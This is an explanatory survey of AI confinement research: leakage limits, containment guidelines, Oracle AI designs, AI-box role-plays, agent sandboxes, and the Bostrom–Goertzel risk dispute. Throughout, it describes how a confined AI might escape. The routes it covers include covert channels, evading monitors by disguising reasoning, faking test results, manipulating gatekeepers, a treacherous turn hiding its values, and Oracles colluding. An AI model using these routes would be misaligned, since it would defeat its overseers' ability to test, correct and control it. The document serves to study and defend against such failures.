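Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, examines what happens to Lampson's cheaper option, the limit on leakage, when both the service and its owner are agents that can reason about each other. The limit itself still holds:

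information leaked ≤ capacity per message × number of messages

Suppose a bill can show any of 1,024 amounts, so that it carries at most ten bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the customer's file contains a million bits, one bill can reveal no more than a hundred-thousandth of it. This limit is less reassuring with a strategic agent than with an ordinary program, because the agent can choose to reveal the most damaging part, which an ordinary program has no reason to do. If the most damaging fact in the file is whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, the agent can reveal it with one of the ten bits.

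For this to work, both agents must recognise which fact to send without using the channel to agree on it. Schroeder de Witt argues that common knowledge about the world can be enough. Limiting the information then limits the harm only if the sender is not strategic, the agents lack the common knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the average amount of information in the answer.

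The last condition can be very demanding. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. For a diagnosis that one person in a hundred has, it carries about 0.08 bits, so even a channel with a capacity of a tenth of a bit would be too large. Ordinary limits still work when the harm depends on many details, such as those of a long technical design.

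The argument is theoretical, and the evidence for its premises is incomplete. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models developed simple ways of hiding messages in text, and preliminary evidence that agents with software tools may be able to set up secure covert channels from published descriptions. To the objection that more capable AI will make better monitors, he replies that better monitors mainly reduce the amount that leaks, while more capable agents do more harm with what still leaks.

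The argument applies less directly to a single AI in a sealed machine, which may have no partner outside and may communicate only with the researchers testing it. But those researchers want to know whether the AI is safe to release, and the answer could fit into one bit. If the AI can fake that answer, even a very narrow channel offers no protection.

### Containers for testing

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) says that an unsafe AI would have a motive to fake its test results. The AI might also try to get more computing resources, hide dormant copies of itself in device firmware, or break into computers on the internet. Cutting the network connection mainly guards against the last of these. It does not protect the test results, the monitoring systems or the hardware from tampering, so researchers might draw the wrong conclusion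 about the AI even if it stays confined.

That explains why the container in the 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues had to do more than block communication. The 2017 guidelines divide the work into seven problems: modelling the threat, balancing security against usability, choosing mechanisms, managing sensitive information, handling human factors, designing tripwires, and keeping the whole container secure when one part fails. Physical isolation is one of five categories of mechanism:

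1. Physical isolation, or airgapping, disconnects the machine from outside networks.
2. Language-based methods use a programming language whose rules prevent a program from introducing new code.
3. Operating-system sandboxes switch off most of the functions available to a program before any risky code runs.
4. Virtual machines use features of the processor to create several levels of access within one computer, each with its own operating system.
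5. Instruction-level emulation imitates a processor in software, one instruction at a time, which makes it very slow.

Babcock and colleagues advise developers to combine mechanisms from different categories, because those in the same category tend to have similar weaknesses. A critical vulnerability had been found within the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined. They therefore propose several layers, so that an AI could attack an outer layer only after breaking through the inner ones. Tripwires would detect signs of an attempt to break through and shut the AI down, ideally before it got any further.

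They thought the AI would probably need a cluster of computers in a data centre rather than a single machine. The computers would be connected to each other but not to the internet, and each would run a trusted enforcement program beside the untrusted AI. At that scale, Barrett and Baum's metal box would be about the size of a building. Graphics processors posed another difficulty because their control software is complicated and needs direct access to the hardware.

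How much of this a laboratory would accept depends on how much it hinders the work. Light containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, is convenient enough for a team that does not think it is close to AGI but wants to prevent an escape if it makes a breakthrough without noticing. Medium containment might stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, or add live supervision that the laboratory tests with drills. Heavy containment is meant for a superintelligence and could involve a data centre in a very inaccessible place. Babcock and colleagues thought that competing developers would probably reject heavy containment because anyone who used it would fall behind.

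People remain a weakness at every level. Only a few need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully, but the AI might be extremely skilful at manipulating them. An employee might also release the AI for ideological reasons, and a working prototype would attract spies.

Babcock and colleagues wanted containment as a tool for developing AIs with more durable safety properties, and described it as "not a long-term solution". One such property was value learning, in which an AI learns what humans value and acts on it. Another was corrigibility, in which an AI helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist their attempts. An AI with both would not need a container, but they thought developers were very unlikely to build one on the first attempt.

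In 2017, they reported that essentially nobody had worked on preventing an AGI from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet. That is no longer true. Schroeder de Witt draws on newer AI control experiments, which test whether monitors can detect hidden aims and rule-breaking in a model's outputs and written reasoning. He reports that monitoring can substantially improve security, but that models can sometimes evade it by disguising their reasoning or adapting to the monitor.

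### The leakproof singularity

An AI that nobody can communicate with or observe may be safe, but it is useless. The philosopher David Chalmers ran into this problem with an idea he called the leakproof singularity. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, he first presented it as the safest route to superintelligence. People would create AI inside simulated worlds with "no red pills", a reference to the pill that lets people leave the simulation in the film *The Matrix*.

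Chalmers came to think that a leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI cannot interest or benefit anyone unless it has some effect on them, and even watching it lets information out. If it can talk to its observers, it might offer to cure diseases or end poverty in exchange for access to the world. Even without conversation, an AI that had read human texts could model its observers and act in whatever way would make them release it.

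Developers would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well as out. But they also design the simulated world, and an intelligent enough inhabitant might learn about them from that world's quirks. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He thought isolation was more likely to work with earlier, less capable AIs, which people might be able to study for some time before giving them any access.

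Isolation is still useful for testing. A sealed AI cannot treat patients or run a business, but researchers can learn how it behaves and use the results to correct it or decide against releasing it. Babcock and colleagues also suggest limiting what it learns, for instance by withholding psychology books and manuals for the hardware it runs on. They expect hiding information to be less effective, however, because an AI cannot learn human values without information about people, and the same information could help it manipulate them. Testing in isolation remains reliable only while the AI is unable to deceive the testers or escape.

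Yampolskiy's aim was similarly limited. He proposed a protocol that might delay harm from a superintelligence while still letting people benefit from it. According to IAI's article *The AI containment problem*, secure long-term confinement is probably impossible, but the hope is that confinement will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

Researchers also disagree about what should happen after the AI passes its tests. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his work, Chalmers doubts Yampolskiy's view that people should never release the AI, even if they have reason to think it benign. He thinks somebody will probably build an unconfined AI smarter than humans sooner or later, and would prefer the first one to be benign. On his view, developers might deliberately end a successful confinement. Any containment after that would have to come from outside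 the AI system.

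## An AI that may only answer questions: confinement by software

A sealed AI cannot help anyone outside the laboratory, so developers who want to use one must open at least one channel to it. They could limit that channel to questions and answers. Barrett and Baum give this arrangement, called Oracle AI, as an example of confinement by software. They note that developers can apply confinement to a seed AI, its improved successors or a finished superintelligence.

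*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Bostrom came up with the name, according to LessWrong's entry *Oracle AI*. The definition restricts what the AI may output, but not who may ask or what they may ask about. An Oracle that can only answer yes or no fits it, and so does one that writes thousand-page plans for a new kind of factory. If people then build the factory, the AI has changed the world just by answering a question. The safety of an Oracle therefore depends heavily on further rules about its users, their questions and the length of its answers.

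Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people could still fall into an Oracle's trap, give in to its manipulation or become dependent on it. Armstrong nevertheless considers Oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, presumably because a general AI can both answer questions and act directly. The comparison holds only if people are equally careful with both. Someone who would never let an AI run a power station might follow an Oracle's instructions for running one, believing that the AI is safely confined.

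### Yampolskiy's rules

Lampson's rules for a confined program dealt with its calls to other programs. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy proposed rules for conversations with an AI. People would supervise, maintain and question the AI only through unintelligent programs that have no means of releasing it. They would ask it only "safe questions". A safe question has a restricted set of answers that all seem equally likely, and people could find the right one without the AI. A group of experts could review the questions beforehand.

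His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. The answer is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Suppose exactly one of the cures works. A scientist who picks at random needs three years half the time and six years the other half, or 4.5 years on average. An honest answer cuts this to three years. A dishonest one raises it to six, and many people could die because of the delay, but an unlucky guess would take just as long.

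This reasoning works for one question but less well for many. Twenty safe questions with two possible answers each can be answered in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. Random choices would produce the most harmful combination about once in a million attempts, but a deceptive AI could choose it deliberately. The AI could therefore lead people to a result they would almost never have reached otherwise, even though they might have reached each individual answer anyway.

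The rules also exclude much of what people would want from a superintelligence, such as a cure that nobody has thought of. After many useful answers, users would be tempted to relax the rules gradually. Yampolskiy believed that his protocol, if implemented correctly, would prevent leaks even if the AI fully understood it. But even ordinary software has bugs, and a superintelligence might need only one to get around the protocol.

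### Two designs for safer Oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a worst case in which at least one of an Oracle's possible answers would eventually lead to its release, and release earns it the highest possible reward. An intelligent Oracle that maximises its reward will then give that answer whatever the question. They propose two designs that remain safe under this assumption.

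One is the counterfactual Oracle, which earns nothing from any answer that people read:

1. People ask for a number that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The Oracle answers, and a random draw determines whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Usually people will see it. In that case, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before they read it.
4. Occasionally nobody will see it. An automated system then waits for the true number and rewards the Oracle for its accuracy.

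The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer and F is the true number. I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a proper scoring rule, under which the Oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting the number it actually expects. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If the share price is equally likely to be 8 or 12, an answer of 10 scores −4 on average, while an answer of 12 scores −8. A manipulative message would earn nothing if people read it and influence nobody if they did not, so the Oracle has no reason to write one.

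The drawback is that the Oracle predicts a world in which nobody has read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Public predictions influenced investors and consumers, so a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. If a company would have earned 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

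The design also requires an automated judge that the Oracle cannot manipulate. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people would have to test the treatment even when the Oracle's answer stays hidden, because otherwise the judge would have no result to compare with the answer. They also could not ask a second Oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first Oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second Oracle's answer.

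A counterfactual Oracle may not be confined in Barrett and Baum's sense, because it can still send the message that would free it. The design only removes the reward for doing so. Nor is the design quite goal safety, which concerns what an AI would do once it had decisive strategic advantage. It fits better in Bostrom's classification of control methods, reproduced by Alfonseca and colleagues, which includes incentives among the ways of controlling an AI's capabilities.

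Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, is a clearer case of confinement. The Oracle is limited either to a list of answers that people believe are safe or to messages that they think are too short to be dangerous. Its reward must depend on one question at a time, or it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

Using several Oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise the two Oracles could collude, because answers that are safe individually may be unsafe together.

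People read every answer from a low-bandwidth Oracle, so some predictions can be self-fulfilling. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. Where success is hard to judge, they suggest comparing the Oracle's choice with a random one. A funder who asks which research project is most promising could fund both, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice did.

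### The people who read the answers

An Oracle easily meets part of Barrett and Baum's definition of confinement, because the restriction is built into the software and installing it has almost no effect on the rest of the world. Whether the restriction also keeps the AI from gaining decisive strategic advantage depends on what people do with the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through what it tells people.

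*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) sets a much stricter standard, under which a contained machine must not leak classified information through the way it computes or through any answer it could give. A single possible question that would draw out a leak is enough to disqualify the machine. Under Barrett and Baum's definition, an Oracle could transform medicine and move the stock market daily and still be confined, as long as this did not give it the power to dominate the world.

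The gatekeeper, the person who could lift the restrictions, is not part of the AI system as Barrett and Baum define it. People could arguably be included, since an operator who carries out the AI's every instruction does the same job as a robot arm. But then vetting and training operators would also count as built-in measures, and little would distinguish confinement from other containment.

If the gatekeeper is outside the system, an Oracle is confined only as far as its software works without the gatekeeper's help. With Yampolskiy's unintelligent programs, the gatekeeper no longer talks to the Oracle, but somebody still has to write those programs and could replace them. An escape could also start outside the laboratory, and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) mentions wars, terrorism and the actions of robot rights activists as possible causes.

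Yudkowsky began a series of role-plays in 2002 to test whether gatekeepers would keep an AI confined. He played the AI in text conversations with volunteers who were confident that they would not release it, but some of them did release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the AI's success rate in informal experiments like these as surprisingly high. Yudkowsky has kept his conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell what changed the volunteers' minds.

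The role-plays show that one person can sometimes talk another out of a firm intention using only text. They do not show how often real guards would give in, because there were only a few games, the players were volunteers, and no actual AI would get out. They also do not show how persuasive an AI could be, since a human played the AI.

### When one bit is enough

Short answers leave less room for persuasion, but they can still do great harm. Schroeder de Witt argued, in discussing leaked secrets, that limiting information does not necessarily limit harm. The same argument applies to an Oracle's answers.

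Suppose a radar system shows incoming missiles and an officer asks an Oracle whether the attack is real. If the radar is wrong and the Oracle answers yes, that single bit of information could start a nuclear war. Limiting the Oracle to one bit per question would not prevent this.

The limit would work if the Oracle and the officer lacked the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful message, but the officer's question already establishes what yes and no will mean. Reducing the channel's capacity does not help much either, because a channel of less than one bit could not reliably carry the answer if yes and no are equally likely. Schroeder de Witt's remaining condition is that the sender is not strategic. A counterfactual Oracle comes close to meeting this condition because it gains nothing from misleading its readers, though it may be able to reason about them.

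One objection is that the argument describes only compression, with the parties' shared knowledge serving as a codebook. Schroeder de Witt accepts this description but thinks the problem is that a strategic sender can choose what to compress based on the damage the message will do. He recommends designing systems to limit harm even if some communication gets through. For an Oracle, this could mean deciding in advance which decisions people may base on its answers.

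Yampolskiy's safe questions partly do this, but they need an extra condition that the person asking can recover from a wrong answer. An officer who thought the alarm equally likely to be true or false, and who could find out by waiting, might consider the radar question safe under Yampolskiy's rules. The scientist asking about cancer cures can recover from a wrong answer by trying the other cure.

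### From chatbots to agents

ChatGPT worked much like an Oracle when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It took in text and returned text, and could not browse the internet. But anyone with an account could ask it about almost anything. Most of the limits on its answers came from training the model to refuse certain requests, not from the surrounding software.

OpenAI began adding tools in March 2023, including a web browser and an interpreter that ran code. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code ran in a sandbox behind a firewall. In October 2024, Anthropic offered developers a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic left much of the confinement to the developers, advising them to use a virtual machine with few privileges and allow access only to approved websites. OpenAI's Operator, released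 in January 2025, could fill in forms and place orders in a web browser, but it prompted the user to confirm important steps. That confirmation is containment rather than confinement, because it depends on a person outside the system.

Somebody must act on an Oracle's answer for it to have any effect, but an agent's command can take effect without anyone reading it. Confinement for agents therefore restricts which commands the surrounding software will carry out. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that does this on Linux. The operating system's kernel enforces the limits, so they do not depend on the language model's judgement. The tool can hold back a program's changes to files, show them to the user, and then commit or discard them.

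*Sandlock* is also meant to start in under ten milliseconds, because an agent may run code that finishes in fifty, which is too short a task to justify setting up a full container. *Sandlock* criticises older tools for lacking built-in control over individual types of web request. OpenAI had placed this kind of restriction on ChatGPT's first browser.

According to *Agentic AI Security* (2025), sandboxing isolates agents strongly but can make them slower and harder to use, and it works best when combined with defences such as monitoring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an environment that their developers had meant to isolate.

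### Hardware and software compared

Physical and software confinement differ considerably in practice, although Barrett and Baum treat a metal box and a piece of code as equally valid examples of confinement. Bostrom's classification also puts physical and informational restrictions together under "boxing".

| | Hardware confinement | Software confinement |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Physical routes out of the machine, whatever program is running | Particular outputs and actions, such as opening a certain file |
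| Who can change it | Someone with physical access | Anyone with the necessary permissions, possibly from far away |
| How people check it | They inspect the machine and measure its emissions | They analyse the code, test it and monitor it while it runs |
| How it fails | Somebody overlooks a route or reconnects the machine | A bug or wrong setting allows a forbidden action |

Software can restrict an AI more precisely than physical barriers can. It can let the AI read one file but not the next, whereas removing a network cable cuts off every website at once. Software limits are also easier to change. With *Sandlock*, the program that manages the agent can adjust the limits while the agent's code is running. But an AI that took control of that program might be able to remove its own restrictions, a risk that a physical barrier such as a metal box does not create.

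Software can be checked before it is installed and again while it runs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) deals with skills, which are add-on packages for agents. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as network access, and an analysis before installation checks that none of its operations require more. But the analysis cannot fully resolve operations that the skill constructs only while it runs, so the guarantee that the skill stays within its declared capabilities holds only if a sandbox checks every action at that point.

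*Agentic AI Security* describes an architecture that goes further, with provable safety assurances for a sandbox around an unverified AI controller. The halting-problem argument does not rule this out, because the proof is about the sandbox, not the AI inside it.

Software confinement also depends on the hardware beneath it. A fault in the processor could undermine even a flawless sandbox, and no sandbox can stop a technician from plugging in a cable. Physical confinement doesn't depend on software in this way, since a shielded and disconnected machine stays that way even if every program on it malfunctions. Neither kind of confinement controls what people do with an answer, so an Oracle confined in both ways might still persuade its reader to build another, unconfined AI.

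## How strict confinement should be: a worked disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel

Stricter confinement gives an AI fewer ways to affect the world, but also gives people fewer chances to teach it and see how it behaves. Baum and colleagues used the fault tree to examine this trade-off, with a published dispute between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel as their example. Goertzel's research centres on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project.

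### What they disagree about

One question is whether people can tell what an AI values while it is still less intelligent than they are. Bostrom thinks an AI could hide its values, and he calls the result the treacherous turn. At first the AI can do only simple tasks that people approve of, so its values hardly matter. Later it realises that its values differ from people's and that people would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew, so it pretends to agree with them. Once it is strong enough, it takes control and acts on the values it hid.

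Goertzel doubts that an AI could keep up the pretence, because lies quickly become hard to keep consistent and the people checking them would be smarter than the AI. He expects an AI with bad values to misbehave before it learns that people object, and before it can fake anything better. Baum and colleagues call this the sordid stumble. In a review article that shares the title of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests experimenting on AIs less intelligent than humans to find the conditions that produce one.

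Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom points out that an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Baum and colleagues describe the two positions using terms from Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015). They place Bostrom with the difficulty thesis, the claim that even careful attempts to make an AI care about human values may fail, and Goertzel with the weak difficulty thesis, the claim only that human values are harder to learn than most other concepts. Sotala once argued for the difficulty thesis but retreated from it, partly because learning algorithms trained on simple language tasks learned a lot about the world as a side effect.

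Baum and colleagues add that the absolute difficulty of creating good values matters less than whether it is easier than creating the ability to take over the world. They point out that almost all humans have acceptable values, but almost none could take over the world. A single bodyguard could have killed even Genghis Khan. They admit that AI minds may be too different from human ones for the comparison to hold. Sotala suggests they might be, because human values may depend on empathy and on needs, such as food, that an AI would not share.

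The remaining question is whether an AI with bad values would improve them by itself. Bostrom expects it to protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. Bostrom (2012) also argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence would not necessarily improve the AI's values. Goertzel replies that people will not pick their AIs at random from all possible minds, and that an AI willing to create successors unlike itself might outcompete one that preserved its goals. He proposes that nearly all superintelligent minds would converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice, though he concedes that values this abstract could be compatible with much that people today would find abhorrent.

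### The probabilities

Baum and colleagues estimated a probability for each man's position on each question, then weighted the positions by how convincing they found them. They set the probability of the tree's other three conditions to 1, assuming that superintelligence is possible, that people build a seed AI that takes off, and that nothing deters the result.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
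|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails (P₃) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals (P₄) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals (P₅) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The dispute about evaluating an AI's values affects P₃, because people who notice bad values early have a weaker AI to contain. Baum and colleagues put Bostrom and Goertzel only 0.1 apart on P₃, since containment also depends on other factors, such as takeoff speed.

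To combine the estimates, they take a weighted average for each condition and multiply the three averages:

P₃ = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51

P₄ = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

P₅ = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

P = 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25

Weighting Bostrom's and Goertzel's estimates equally gives 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 ≈ 0.26. Bostrom's estimates alone give 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51, and Goertzel's give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Most of this fivefold difference comes from P₄ and P₅, the questions about goals. Bostrom's P₄ is 2.25 times Goertzel's and his P₅ is 1.9 times Goertzel's, but his P₃ is only 1.2 times Goertzel's.

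Baum and colleagues infer that Bostrom and Goertzel both seem to regard superintelligence as a major risk, since even a 10% chance of catastrophe could justify extensive regulation. But the 10% figure comes from Baum and colleagues, not Goertzel. In his review, Goertzel says only that the odds of advanced AI killing everyone are "not that high", and he doubts that governments could regulate its development.

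### How far to trust the result

Baum and colleagues present the numbers mainly as an illustration. They made the estimates with little effort and say that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also think it is far from certain that anyone will build a seed AI. If the chance of someone building one were one in ten, the overall risk would fall from 0.25 to 0.025. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be wrong, in which case the true probability could be almost anything.

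Some of the evidence behind the weights is also out of date. Baum and colleagues favoured the sordid stumble partly because the AIs of 2017 could learn to recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people by lying. Schroeder de Witt reports that more recent language models can sometimes evade monitoring by disguising their reasoning. Yet raising the weight on the treacherous turn from 0.1 to 0.9 only increases the overall risk from 0.25 to 0.29, because the two estimates of P₃ are close. Someone who thinks deception would usually defeat containment should change those estimates rather than the weight.

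Multiplying the averages also assumes that the disputes are independent, so that learning Bostrom is right about one would not change the odds that he is right about the others. If instead either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about everything, with equal probability, the risk is the average of 0.513 and 0.1, or about 0.31 rather than 0.26.

The disputes seem to be connected. Sotala lists deception among the reasons teaching might fail, because an AI that had learned the wrong values would behave during testing as if it had learned the right ones. The treacherous turn could therefore raise P₄ as well as P₃. The convergence of values that Goertzel describes also affects more than P₅, because it could move an AI away from good values as well as towards them. Barrett and Baum count goal stability among the measures humans might build into a seed AI, so such drift would be a failure under P₄.

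### What stricter confinement costs

In the analysis by Baum and colleagues, stricter confinement lowers P₃ but may raise P₄. An AI might learn human values roughly the way image-recognition systems learn to recognise faces, from many examples and with help from human trainers, and isolation could deprive it of both the examples and the help.

Because the model multiplies the two probabilities, stricter confinement reduces the risk only if

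(new P₃ ÷ old P₃) × (new P₄ ÷ old P₄) < 1

Halving P₃ is worthwhile as long as P₄ less than doubles. If confinement leaves P₅ unchanged, P₅ does not affect the comparison. The best level of strictness therefore depends on how well people can evaluate and teach an AI, not on whether it would correct its own values.

Baum and colleagues did not estimate how P₃ and P₄ change with strictness, so they could not say what level is best. But their figures suggest why Bostrom and Goertzel might choose differently. On Bostrom's estimates, teaching will probably fail anyway, so isolating the AI gives up little. Even if isolation made failure certain, P₄ would rise only from 0.9 to 1, and the overall risk would still fall if isolation cut P₃ from 0.6 to below 0.54. On Goertzel's estimates, teaching is more likely to succeed, so isolation could give up more. If it raised P₄ from 0.4 to 1, P₃ would have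 to fall from 0.5 to below 0.2 to reduce the overall risk.

The following example is only illustrative, because the effects of confinement in it are invented. Take the estimates in the table as describing an unconfined AI, and compare two kinds of confinement:

- Under supervised confinement, the AI has no internet connection but works with trainers every day. P₃ falls to 60% of its original value, and the chance of successfully teaching the AI safe goals falls to 80% of what it was.
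- Under sealed confinement, the AI has almost no contact with people. P₃ falls to 40% of its original value, but the chance of successful teaching falls to 20% of what it was.

On Goertzel's estimates, teaching an unconfined AI succeeds with probability 0.6. Supervision reduces this to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so P₄ becomes 0.52. The other values follow in the same way.

| Confinement | Risk on Bostrom's estimates | Risk on Goertzel's estimates |
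|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.513 | 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.100 |
| Supervised | 0.36 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.315 | 0.30 × 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.078 |
| Sealed | 0.24 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.223 | 0.20 × 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.088 |

Confinement has the same effects in both columns, but sealing is best on Bostrom's estimates and supervision is best on Goertzel's.

Baum and colleagues suggest that developers might preserve much of a sealed AI's chance of learning safe goals by putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflections inside the confinement. If this let the AI keep 80% of its original chance, the risk on Goertzel's estimates would be 0.20 × 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.052, and sealing would be the best option for both Bostrom and Goertzel.

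Large language models have since learned a great deal about human values from stored text, but an AI can know what people value without valuing it. Sotala describes someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who was socially successful, even charismatic, despite believing until rather late in life that other people cried as a deliberate social strategy. A sealed AI could likewise learn to give the right answers from its records without adopting the values behind them.

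### The case for connecting an AI to the world

Baum and colleagues quote Bostrom's proposal for a single international project to build superintelligence as evidence that he favours strong confinement. In that proposal, he wants to isolate the project's scientists, who might communicate with the outside world only through one carefully vetted channel. Like other restrictions on staff, this could be containment but not confinement. In his review, Goertzel objects mainly to giving a small elite control over the technology. The passage is therefore little evidence of how strictly either man would confine an AI.

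Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argue for connection in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They worry about an AI that modifies itself in isolation, and think it is less likely to veer off in an unexpected direction if people and other AIs are closely involved in the changes. They describe this involvement as almost the opposite of confining an AI to a box.

Goertzel and Pitt also want to connect the AI to the internet, where it could learn from many people at once. For example, it could control characters in online games and get feedback on its behaviour from human players. Developers could draw on social media and Wikipedia to find broadly shared values to help set the AI's main goals. A stored collection of texts could not fully replace this kind of teaching. Goertzel and Pitt think an AI needs to make moral choices in real situations and have a teacher reward or reproach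 it and explain why. They doubt that abstract lessons about justice would help an AI that had not yet learned to share.

Goertzel (2016), in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, calls the underlying claim the value learning thesis. Under this thesis, an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it those values interactively while its intelligence grows towards the human level. An earlier version, which Sotala quotes, adds the condition that the AI has little computing power beyond what it needs to carry out its teachers' requests. An internet connection could undermine that condition, because the AI might use it to get more hardware as well as more teachers.

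Goertzel and Pitt's argument also requires the AI to have a strong built-in motivation to consult others about changes to itself, so connecting it is not enough. As Barrett and Baum point out, the argument also requires a soft takeoff. Goertzel and Pitt consider it impossible to estimate how much their methods would improve the odds, and they think short posts and arguments online are a poor source of shared values. They give a plausible reason to expect a lower P₄, but no evidence of how much lower it would be or whether the gain would outweigh the greater risk of escape.

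Isolation could also raise P₃ if it prevents people from observing the AI. Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to misbehave early and reveal them, but this requires that the AI can do enough to misbehave and that people can notice. Suppose that sealing the AI hid so many warning signs that containment failed as often as it would have without confinement. On Goertzel's estimates, the risk would then be 0.50 × 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.22, more than twice the risk from an unconfined AI. Baum and colleagues leave this possibility out, since confinement only lowers P₃ in their analysis. Barrett and Baum concede in a footnote that confinement does not necessarily make an AI safer, and this would be a clear example.

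But developers don't have to restrict all of an AI's connections equally. They could keep it off the internet and limit its hardware while letting teachers work with it and researchers record what it does. This would preserve much of the interaction that Goertzel and Pitt want without giving the AI an easy way to obtain more computing power. However, the AI would regularly deal with people it might deceive, so the arrangement is much safer if Goertzel is right about the sordid stumble than if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn.

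## AI systems that police other AI systems

Confinement restricts only the AI it is built into, so a laboratory that confines its own AI does nothing about an unconfined one in another laboratory. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call such measures local. Global measures would keep every AI on Earth from being dangerous, and two of the four groups of global measures in the paper rely on AIs to restrain other AIs.

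Barrett and Baum use the term "AI enforcement" for AI systems policing other AI systems, and it is their main example of containment that is not confinement. Any AI in their model, from a seed AI to a finished superintelligence, could be the enforcer or its target, though Barrett and Baum expect more intelligent AIs to be better enforcers.

### What enforcement requires

An AI that polices other AIs must be both able and motivated to stop them. An AI that could shut down every rival may still let a dangerous one grow if it cares only about an unrelated task, such as scheduling container ships. A motivated AI is also of no use if its rivals can outwit it.

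Barrett and Baum add that the first AI or AIs might gain a strategic advantage and keep it. They could then block any enforcer introduced later, so developers would have to design the first AI to be the enforcer. But no team can be sure of being first, and if every team follows this advice, the world could end up with several AIs, each instructed to stop the others.

Turchin and colleagues point out that an American AI's preventing the creation of a Chinese one might be an act of war. A government that learned of such a plan might even launch a nuclear strike to stop the AI's creation.

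Enforcement can also undermine goal safety. Barrett and Baum list interference by an adversary as one way an AI's goals could become unsafe, and give AI enforcement as an example. An enforcer that tries to disable a rival by altering its code might remove the rival's concern for people without stopping it, which would make the rival more dangerous.

### The 2015 survey

Barrett and Baum drew heavily on Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) for their list of interventions. The survey presents enforcement as a response to a weakness of confinement, which is that people may have to guard machines far more intelligent than themselves.

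Armstrong proposed a chain in which people check an AI slightly more capable than they are, that AI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy suspect that this replaces the problem of building one safe AI with a harder problem involving many. An AI anywhere in the chain could misjudge the smarter one above it, and people would still need a trustworthy AI at the bottom.

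J. S. Hall expected a great variety of AIs, with the moral ones keeping the unsafe ones in check. Goertzel and Pitt proposed a community of AIs of roughly equal intelligence that police each other, so that none has to control a much smarter mind.

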